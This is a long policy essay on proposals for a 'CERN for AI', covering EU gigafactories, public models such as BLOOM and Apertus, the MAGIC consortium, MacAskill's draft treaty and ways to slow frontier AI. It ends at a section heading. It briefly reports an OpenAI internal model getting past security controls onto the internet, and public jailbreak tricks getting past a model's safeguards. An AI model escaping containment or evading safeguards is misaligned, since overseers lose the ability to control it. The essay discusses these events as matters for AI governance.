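Hoos and Irgens, who accused the Commission of borrowing CERN's name, lead CAIRNE, the research network formerly called CLAIRE. They object mainly to the institutional form of the Commission's plans. They credit CERN's success to its treaty, purely public funding, a single site, a council on which each country has both a scientist and a political delegate, and researchers who stay for a while and then take what they have learned home. Gigafactories spread across Europe would have few of these features, and Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's AI science programme as largely a bundle of research calls. They want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to found a proper centre themselves. They are not neutral, since their network has long campaigned for one.

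When von der Leyen announced the Commission's gigafactories in February 2025, she described a different purpose, which was to let all scientists and companies, not just the biggest, develop very large models. In December 2026 she told a conference in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous (*8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Hürriyet Daily News). On this view, Europe needs enough computing capacity that nobody can cut it off, and it can get more by attracting private investors than by waiting for a treaty.

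Hoos and Irgens are right that the gigafactory plan isn't a CERN. It hasn't moved especially fast either, since the invitation to bid came 17 months after von der Leyen's announcement. But who controls the chips matters more to the pace of frontier AI than a treaty does. Seven gigafactories with seven sets of customers would support many medium-sized projects, but no customer could easily combine all the sites for one very large training run.

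### How far behind public models have been

BLOOM is still the most international public model. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers from over 70 countries released it in July 2022. Hugging Face coordinated them, and France gave them about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM covered 46 human languages, and anyone could download its weights.

BLOOM did worse on common tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, even though it came out two years later, had slightly more weights, and its developers used slightly more compute. When Stanford researchers compared models in late 2022, BLOOM correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give 25%. The original GPT-3 answered about 42% correctly, and the best OpenAI model in the comparison about 57%. The comparison is a little unfair to BLOOM because the exam was in English, which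 made up only about 30% of its training text.

Later public models have been better, though the gap in compute between them and companies' models has grown. Developers estimate training compute as six times the number of weights in a model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. The table uses this rule for three public models. The companies' figures are published numbers, except for Grok 4's, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

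| Public model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | A large company model of the time | Its training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Google's PaLM | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| EuroLLM-9B | December 2024 | 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

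The companies used about 6 times as much compute as BLOOM's developers, 170 times as much as EuroLLM's and 80 times as much as Apertus's. A group of European universities and companies built EuroLLM with EU support. They wanted a small model that handled all 24 official EU languages and ran on cheap equipment, not a frontier model.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. They published its weights, code and the recipe for its training data, which few companies do, and trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers compared its performance with that of Meta's Llama 3, which had come out 17 months earlier and was somewhat weaker than GPT-4, released in March 2023. Apertus was therefore about two and a half years behind the frontier.

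A larger European effort, OpenEuroLLM, began in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37.4 million, roughly a thousandth of what the Centre for Future Generations wants for its lab. Public projects so far have had small budgets, so their results can't show what a large one would achieve.

### Pooling for science and for safety tests

CERN itself has turned to a company for help with AI, signing a statement of intent in October 2026 with the French developer Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model". Physicists now use a chain of specialised algorithms to reconstruct the particles in each collision from detector signals. According to CERN, the partners want to train one model on billions of simulated collisions and use it for several of these steps, as well as to spot unexpected signals and judge designs for future detectors. CERN has almost a million terabytes of data and expects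 ten times as many collisions after an upgrade around 2030. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that neither side gave a timetable or a budget.

This work suits an applied body because CERN has data that no company could produce and Mistral knows how to train large models. A model of proton collisions wouldn't raise general AI capabilities. Mistral's engineers might learn something useful for their other models, but probably not enough to advance frontier capabilities.

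The mathematician Koukoulopoulos wrote *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academic research, with free basic access for every researcher and larger allocations for projects that apply. He suggests that the EU and Canada build it together. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, and the EU has committed up to €10 billion of public money to AI gigafactories.

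Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons for not leaving frontier AI to private companies:

- Scientists sometimes work with confidential or classified data, and need to know who is accountable if it leaks.
- Their prompts contain unpublished ideas, which a company's systems might later reproduce.
- Companies gain from fast and spectacular results, while science also needs checking, proper credit and human understanding. Julia Stadlmann spent two years improving a record on the gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.
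- The best models are often unreleased, so only researchers whom the companies choose can use them. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model well ahead of any it sold.

A public body could deal with the first two problems by running an existing open model on its own computers instead of training one. It could reduce the third by setting its own rules on credit and verification, although Koukoulopoulos accepts that it couldn't stop companies from publishing first. Only the fourth requires a public model as good as the companies' unreleased ones. Building one would make the body an additional lab, and is the part of his proposal that depends most on money.

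Safety testing has needed much less money. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American testers found that publicly known tricks usually got past the safeguards they tested on Anthropic's model. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of such institutes. Its members have since run joint exercises, including one led by Singapore that checked models' safeguards in ten languages.

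These tests suggest that a safety-only body could get access to new models by agreement. But the companies took part voluntarily and decided when to release the models, so the testing gave governments more information but no way to delay a release.

### What €30 billion would buy

Petropoulos and colleagues repeat the Centre for Future Generations' estimate that its proposed lab would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that much of this money would go toward computing. To compete with the leading companies by 2026, the lab would probably need about 200,000 GB200 chips on at most five linked campuses. As 2026 ends, no European public body has close to that much computing power.

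The lab's budget averages €10–12 billion a year over three years, or about $12.5 billion a year at $1.15 to the euro. Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), reports planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The lab would add less than 2% to their combined total of up to about $740 billion.

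This comparison makes the lab look too small, because the companies don't spend all that money on developing better models. They also build warehouses, and they use most of their chips to serve customers. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the money goes to developing models, so the table below shows the comparison for three assumed shares.

The last two columns convert differences in budget into years. Suppose a company's budget is k times the lab's, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls c-fold each year. The lab can afford what the company can afford today after t years, where c<sup>t</sup> = k, so t = ln k / ln c. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, but that is the cost of using a model. Training costs are the better guide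 here, and Epoch AI's older estimates of progress in training methods and chips suggest that they fall about fourfold a year.

| Assumed share of company spending that goes into better models | Lab's budget compared with the average of the four companies | Lag if costs fall 13-fold a year | Lag if costs fall fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 13 months | 23 months |
| 25% | 27% | 6 months | 11 months |
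| 10% | 68% | 2 months | 3 months |

The bottom row, in which the lab nearly keeps up, rests on assumptions that favour the lab. The calculation compares it with an average company instead of the leader, and assumes that it spends as skilfully as companies with years of practice, which BLOOM's developers did not manage. It also leaves out the time needed to set up the lab. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026), so their spending has grown by about 80% in a year. If that growth continued for the two years it might take to set up the lab, the lag in the middle row would grow from 11 months to nearly two years. A slump in AI investment would shorten the lag.

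Falling costs therefore help a public lab reach today's frontier sooner, but the lab doesn't catch up because companies use the same savings to move further ahead. A lag of one to two years seems a reasonable guess for a lab of this size. That would be shorter than Apertus's lag, but still too long for the lab to raise the highest capability reached.

Such a lab would mainly spread capability, and perhaps less than its supporters expect. Chinese open models are only months behind the frontier, so a public model two years behind would offer little that people can't already download and would add little to the danger of misuse. It would be more useful to governments that don't trust Chinese models, speakers of neglected languages, and scientists who need to know what data a model was trained on. It would become much more important if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights.

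### A few good ideas

A lab can advance the frontier without having the best model if companies use what it publishes. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less money than its American rivals, as evidence that "the deepest pockets" need not win. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's o1, and explained how it had trained the model. Other developers quickly adopted the method, as they had the transformer.

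The lab could have a larger effect than its share of spending suggests, because a published idea reaches every company at once. In the middle row of the table, the lab does 27% as much research as an average company. If half of what it discovers is new to the leading company, the leader has about 13% more research to draw on. Extra research usually brings diminishing returns. If the leader's speed rises only with the square root of its research, it would move 6 or 7% faster, and an advance that would have taken a year would arrive about three weeks sooner. These assumptions are rough, but they give some idea of the size of the effect.

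The effect could be smaller because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the lab couldn't afford to test its ideas at the largest scale. The companies may also have found the same things already and kept them secret. On the other hand, averages are a poor guide to what a lab looking for entirely new designs would achieve. Most of its ideas would probably fail, but one as good as the transformer could speed up every developer by much more than three weeks.

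A lab that copies the companies two years later hardly affects the frontier, however many chips it buys. EFAI will be much smaller, but it has a better chance of advancing the frontier if it publishes research on new designs. Governments that want a public lab but don't want to speed up frontier AI should therefore look more closely at what it publishes than at the size of its data centre. For example, they could have it publish safety methods and medical data but hold back new ways to make training more efficient.

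### Would the companies hurry?

DeepSeek also provides the best recent evidence that a new competitor can make the leaders speed up. Within days of R1's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. R1 was free, but it was a few months behind OpenAI's best model.

That fits the race models, in which a rival affects the leaders only if it is close behind them. BLOOM and Apertus were also free, but they were years behind and don't seem to have changed any company's plans. An additional lab one to two years behind would be more like them than like DeepSeek. It might take some customers from the companies' cheaper models and slightly reduce their income, but the companies' most profitable customers tend to want the best model available.

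Political pressure depends less on how good a lab's models are. At the Paris conference where EFAI's founders had just presented their plans, Emmanuel Macron said of AI that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Officials in Washington or Beijing who already oppose slowing down could cite his words as a reason to carry on, even if the European lab never builds a competitive model. A public lab that had a safety mission, or that invited American and Chinese researchers, would give them less to cite.

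## Putting frontier AI in one body: faster or slower?

Public AI projects have so far left frontier development to companies. An exclusive international body would take over that work, because states would forbid or license the most advanced development everywhere else. It could go faster because it would have more chips and knowledge than any single company. With no close competitor, it could also slow down without losing its lead.

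### How MAGIC would work

The MAGIC consortium is the design most clearly meant to slow AI. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two limits on the size of training runs. Developers who passed the lower limit would report to their own governments and accept regular audits. States would normally prohibit training runs above the higher limit outside the consortium. Cloud-computing companies could enforce this at first, since they already track how much computing their customers use. Later, member states would keep a register of advanced AI chips. They would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

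The proposed ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would now be drastic. Switzerland's Apertus, a public model about two and a half years behind the frontier, used six times that limit, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better training methods let smaller runs produce equally capable models. If such methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the limit would have to fall ninefold in two years to block the same capabilities.

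The consortium's researchers would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet. They could go to prison for leaking secrets, and their contracts would bar them from similar work after they left. The consortium would start with narrow scientific systems, such as tools for medical research, and share the results among its members. It would build general-purpose AI only later.

Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a single centre might slow safety research, which benefits from a variety of approaches, and said a network of fewer than ten laboratories might do better. They also said safety research could backfire. Researchers might make AI easier to understand by getting the same ability out of a smaller model, and if that method leaked, other developers could use it to make the largest models much more capable. They didn't discuss whether states would agree to any of this,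 though they suggested that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, drafted a treaty in January 2026 for the American-led project introduced in the first section. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make chips. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI.

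Developers in member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. They would also have to let inspectors check that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at half that limit. But frontier runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so on that trend they would have passed the limit around the end of 2025. As drafted, the treaty would therefore cover the leading companies' current work but not most smaller developers. The project could change the limit later.

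The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, whether or not they joined, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty omits this condition.

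His list of major decisions doesn't include starting a larger training run or pausing one. Members would have to agree by a two-thirds vote on a "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the safety measures a developer needs before it moves on to more capable AI. Unless that policy prevented it, the United States could decide alone when to begin the next run.

The other founders would have two ways to stop it. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down all the centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and split the key among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a mathematical curve and gives each founder one point on it. With nine founders, any six points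 would determine the curve, while five would reveal nothing about the key.

MacAskill accepts that the project's very large training runs would bring AGI sooner. He gives one reason in a footnote to Forethought's copy of his note, *An international project to develop AGI*. Once AI can do research, people will be able to put far more labour into safety, so he would rather have extra time after that than before.

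He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and too much power in one place, and admits that many of his details are probably wrong. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote the note, and now thinks it more likely that automated research will speed up progress only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If he is right about either, a project built to pause at a sudden, dangerous moment would be less useful. He also suspects that the United States would reject the shut-off switches. Instead, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

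### A head start of about a year

Suppose that n companies each have enough compute for a training run of the same size, and that the largest runs normally grow g-fold a year. If the companies merged, they could make a run n times larger. One company alone would have reached that size after t years, where g<sup>t</sup> = n, so the merger brings the larger run forward by

t = ln n / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth rate at fivefold a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

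| Increase in the largest run | Time gained if runs grow 4-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |

Merging five equal companies therefore gains about a year. At the current rate of growth, MacAskill's runs, three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise make, would gain 8 or 17 months. The gain comes only once, because after the merger there are no more companies to absorb. If the merged project then kept growing its runs fivefold a year, it would stay a year ahead of where the largest company would have been.

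The leading companies have unequal amounts of compute, so the gain from a merger depends on their combined compute divided by that of the largest. If the largest had 40% of the total, the merger would multiply its compute by 2.5 and gain only about seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, and anyone planning a merger could use these figures instead of assuming the companies are equal.

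Governments could also bring in chips that the leading developers don't have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside those companies. The top companies may control much more of it within a few years, and their growth would then depend on how fast factories make chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate, a merger of five equal companies would gain 21 months instead of 12.

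A merged project would need time to make full use of its combined computing power. The companies' chips are in different places, and a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so engineers would at first have to train one model across several distant sites. Because progress also depends on better methods, an extra year's growth in compute would probably advance capabilities less than a year of ordinary progress does.

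### Pooled secrets, public money and automated research

A merger would also pool the companies' secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies has one secret method that cuts the compute needed to train an equally good model by 20%. Each company already uses its own method, so adding the other four would reduce the compute it needs to 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of the current amount. That reduction is equivalent to nearly seven months of growth at the current rate. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the companies have surely made some of the same discoveries.

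Governments could make training runs larger still by promising to buy huge numbers of chips years in advance, building power stations for the project and relaxing planning rules for data centres. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, so a run ten times larger might cost $10 trillion. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase looks unrealistic unless the project starts soon, though a threefold increase is easier to imagine.

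Automated AI research could matter more than either. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expect it to determine the pace of progress within a few years. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), they write that AI systems may do a significant share of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic's Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems.

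Five separate companies each have their own AI researchers, who often unknowingly repeat each other's experiments. A merged project could run all of them on shared results. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of the amount of research, as in the earlier estimate for a public lab, five times as much research would make the project about 2.2 times as fast as one company that learned nothing from the others. The real difference would be smaller because the companies do learn from each other. But unlike the jump in compute, this gain could last. MacAskill's treaty would also require developers in member countries to get the project's approval before building AI that could do such research, which would concentrate the most dangerous ability inside the project.

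A merger could also leave the project with fewer new ideas, as Wu and colleagues' findings about large teams suggest. MAGIC's secrecy would make this worse, since its researchers couldn't freely discuss their work even with colleagues.

### Excluded countries and stolen models

Countries outside the project might respond by speeding up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western governments merged their leading AI developers. China might then merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently than the West. It might also try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

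If China responded by merging five equal companies of its own, and its training runs had been growing at the same rate, the head-start formula implies that it would also gain a year. The American lead would stay the same, so neither side would have more time to pause, and both would reach dangerous abilities a year earlier.

MacAskill tries to give countries outside the project a reason not to race. Those that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that continued would lose all trade in AI and AI-dependent products. He also left Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join. But China would still have to accept a project in which the United States could decide most questions alone. As with the Baruch plan for nuclear energy, the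 country that is behind may see the offer as a way to keep it behind.

MAGIC would be less threatening in this respect, because Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that the United States and China would both champion it. They suggested Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both. But if both countries joined, each would find it harder to keep secrets from the other. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that all members take part in the ban while only a carefully chosen group worked on the most advanced research.

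A single project would also be a more attractive target for thieves. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10% chance per year of having its best model's weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. A merged project would be safer by this measure if its chance of theft was below 41%, which doesn't seem hard to achieve with military-grade security. But a thief would get the best model in the world, trained with everyone's methods.

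According to Forethought's analysis of Western mergers, foreign intelligence services might attack a single project earlier and harder than they attack the companies now, before the project had finished its defences. The analysis adds that a very large project might have more buildings and staff to protect than the companies it replaced, and that governments could improve security at several companies without merging them. Splitting the encryption key between founders, as MacAskill suggests, would protect stored weights, but the chips still have to decrypt a model whenever someone uses it.

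### What a monopoly could slow

In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks to improve their security and alignment. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a merged project turned its twelve-month head start into a lead over everyone else, it could absorb eight six-week delays and still be ahead.

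Competition hasn't prevented all pauses. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got past security controls and onto the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had also described an earlier pause, after a breach at Hugging Face. But these pauses were short. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

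A merger might reduce racing less than it seems to. Teams inside one project can still compete for chips and promotion, and Forethought points out that governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety when customers or staff prefer careful developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people turn down other companies for Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. A monopoly wouldn't face this pressure. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, so he has an interest in believing it works.

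Licensing could slow the companies even if the project moved quickly. Under MacAskill's treaty, a company that wanted to train a larger model would have to prove that it wasn't building an automated researcher. This might be difficult, since AI that is good at programming is also useful for AI research. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the limit and get more out of each computing operation. Capabilities would still improve, but more slowly than if companies could use compute freely.

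Bureaucracy could slow a merged project unintentionally, but the delays would have to be severe to outweigh the effects of the merger. Suppose separate companies would make their largest runs five times larger every 12 months. If the merged project took 14 months to achieve the same increase because its members needed time to agree, its growth would fall to about fourfold a year, and the companies would need seven years to overtake it. If it took 24 months, they would overtake it after two years. A project as slow as ITER would therefore lose its head start quickly, while one with ordinary committee delays could stay ahead for long enough to matter. Slow committees would also be a poor substitute for a planned pause, because they could delay a security repair as easily as a training run.

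### Who would decide to wait?

MAGIC's researchers would have to stop building if they couldn't prove their AI safe. Nobody can yet prove that for a general-purpose model, so applying the rule strictly would keep the consortium at its first stage indefinitely. Hausenloy and colleagues didn't say who would judge the proof or how members would vote on it. They expected states to join for benefits such as medical advances and, eventually, the automation of much of the economy. Governments that had paid for those benefits and waited years for them would have a strong reason to accept weaker evidence of safety.

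The founders' motives in MacAskill's proposal favour waiting even less. He argues that the United States should join mainly because the project would entrench American dominance, share the cost, attract foreign talent and secure the supply of chips. Other countries might add threats, such as refusing to sell the machines that print advanced chips. These benefits and threats might persuade the United States to join, but they wouldn't give it a reason to pause afterwards.

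Profit would also discourage a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project expected its next model to make a profit of $400 billion a year. A three-month pause would delay $100 billion of that, $52 billion of it American. The officials who decided on the pause would also have to explain it to voters who had heard that the project existed to beat China. According to Forethought's analysis of Western mergers, a country that merges its companies to win a race may likewise find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. The Manhattan Project suggests that this risk is serious, since its leaders kept going after they learned how far behind Germany was.

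The smaller founders might be more cautious, but the shut-off switches are a clumsy way to act on that caution. MacAskill included them to stop the United States from seizing the project after it had built AGI. A Dutch or Japanese prime minister who used them just to get three more months of testing would damage their own country's investment and provoke its most important ally, so the smaller founders would probably use the switches only in an emergency.

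A better approach would be to change what happens when members disagree. Under the draft, training can continue unless the United States wants to stop or the agreed safety policy forbids it. The members could instead require a two-thirds vote before each larger run, so that training would pause if they couldn't agree. The United States, with 52% of the vote, would then need another 14.7 percentage points. Without support from later members, it would need almost all of the 15% that the other founders hold.

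Even this safeguard could fail if companies bought the whole 23% set aside for later members, because those shares would carry no votes. If the members counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could pass a two-thirds vote alone. The requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree would prevent that, but the treaty text omits it.

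Fixed waiting periods would depend less on anyone's motives at the time. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. Members of an exclusive body could write a longer wait into the treaty before they knew which model it would delay or how much money was at stake. They could still repeal it, but they would have to do so openly.

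### Too much power in one project

Forethought's analysis of merging Western AI projects tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project could keep its best AI to itself or charge very high prices for it, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to earn money. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to obey one person. The project would also work so closely with the American government that neither could easily restrain the other. The analysis calls these conclusions very uncertain and suggests that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

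*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, argues that people should worry about any single project that gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would in practice become a world government if AI starts improving itself quickly enough.

MacAskill shares this concern, which is his main reason for wanting several democracies in charge. Each member would fear being overpowered by the others and would demand checks, so the project would have more checks than one run by the United States alone. His conclusion differs from that of the earlier Forethought analysis partly because he compares an international project with a purely American one, while the earlier analysis compared one Western project with several. An international body could therefore be safer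 than a national monopoly but more dangerous than competing companies under good regulation.

Some remedies for concentrated power would bring the race back. Forethought earlier suggested requiring a leading project to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as chips. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and methods stayed the same, buyers would be at most 17 months behind. Methods also improve, so the real gap would be shorter. This would make it harder for anyone to dominate the world, but it would also give the leader less time to pause before a buyer caught up.

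Two other arrangements would keep more control over the pace. One central project could do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. The project would control the largest training runs but not how everyone used AI. Alternatively, governments could leave the companies separate and make each one get approval from a common authority, which wouldn't need its own laboratory, before training significantly more capable AI.

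### Inspectors before a laboratory

Some people who want strict limits on AI think governments should negotiate those limits before setting up a joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI". They expect that another public lab would do nothing to restrain the companies, and they think merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under a pause is unrealistic. They would have governments first agree on "red lines", such as a ban on AI that improves itself without human control, and then appoint inspectors to check that developers comply.

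Red lines already have some support to build on. In 2024, leading AI companies voluntarily committed in Seoul to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Altman and Demis Hassabis have both called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The history of the ozone treaties also fits the argument. Governments signed a general convention in 1985, before they had agreed on specific limits, and added the limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

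Nuclear history fits less well. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, 11 years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. The agency's founders wanted it to promote peaceful nuclear technology as well as prevent military use. Countries joined partly to get reactors and expertise. The agency's inspection powers grew later.

This supports the best reply to the critics, which is that under a bare ban countries would give something up and get only safety in return. Hausenloy and colleagues and MacAskill would both give members a share of the benefits, and MacAskill would extend it to countries that merely stop training. *Taking control* (2023) adds that a worldwide limit on compute would let MAGIC's researchers study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race. A ban could end safely only if someone did that research while it was in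 force.

MacAskill agrees with critics that strong versions are far from anything governments would accept today, but he thinks a sudden event could change political opinion and that it would help to have a good plan ready. The critics' own proposal of binding red lines needs such a change too, because the United States and China would have to accept foreign inspectors in their most valuable data centres, which isn't obviously easier than founding a laboratory.

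The critics are still right that inspection has to come first. An exclusive body can't enforce its monopoly until someone can detect secret training runs, and its members can't safely pause if they don't know what others are doing. Governments would need inspectors for either plan. Once inspection worked, they could decide whether a joint laboratory would add enough to justify the concentration of power.

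### Slowing down without joint research

Several leading AI companies have called for ways to slow down without merging. In June 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki wrote that there should eventually be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. They didn't propose that it do research, and their essay warns against concentrated power. The essay also lists building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, so the organisation would need to be able to restrain OpenAI's own plans.

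Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" in the same month, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. Scientific American found the idea short on details, though Anthropic said that all the leading developers would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex kind of arms control, because several well-funded developers in different countries would have to agree.

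In a more specific plan from November 2026, Amodei calls for American law to require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would seek an understanding with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. Lotz reports that on the day Amodei published this plan, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

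A company can support a shared waiting period more easily than a pause of its own, because if every American developer waits 75 days, the leader keeps its lead over the others. But Chinese developers would gain up to two and a half months each time unless they waited too. Some Chinese observers already distrust the proposals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. An understanding with China would probably need inspectors whom both countries trust more than they trust the companies.

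The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, wants to go much further. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, sets out how governments could prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people. MIRI researchers later developed a fuller agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor smaller ones, track AI chips and outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer.

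MIRI's agreement therefore sets the same limit as MAGIC but allows no laboratory to exceed it, much like the ban without a laboratory described in the first section. This avoids the question of who would control such a laboratory, but it relies even more on inspection. As training methods improve, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed combining inspection with joint development. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency would check their rules. Only countries that passed would be allowed to import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could then carry out the largest training runs in a partnership with companies. The inspectors and the countries that supply chips would hold most of the power to slow development, so a slowdown wouldn't depend entirely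 on the partnership restraining itself. But China wouldn't be a partner, and the race between it and the partnership would continue if the inspectors failed to hold both to the same limits.

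## Speeding helpful AI while holding back dangerous AI

Most plans for an exclusive body restrict AI by the size of the training run. Such a rule would stop a company from training a very large model, whether the model was meant to help governments foresee wars or to automate AI research. MacAskill thinks this is a mistake, and says he made it in his own earlier proposals. If a body could restrict only dangerous kinds of AI and pay for helpful kinds, governments wouldn't have to choose between advancing AI and slowing it.

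### The order in which technologies arrive

MacAskill's argument applies an older idea, differential development. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes it as changing the relative timing of inventions to reduce a particular risk. The approach works only if governments can predict a technology's effects and change its timing.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts from a conjecture by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept, that people will eventually develop every important capability as long as science continues. If he is right, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, and safety depends on having protection ready before the danger arrives. Protection can modify a harmful technology, as carbon capture does to a power station. It can also shield people from the harm, as a vaccine does, or replace the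 technology, as solar power can replace coal.

Speeding up helpful technology is politically easier than banning dangerous technology, because one willing funder can develop a vaccine that every other funder has turned down, while a ban fails if one country ignores it. Sandberg also warns that the approach is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and mix benefits with harms. This warning applies to frontier AI, which is highly general-purpose.

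### MacAskill's selective monopoly

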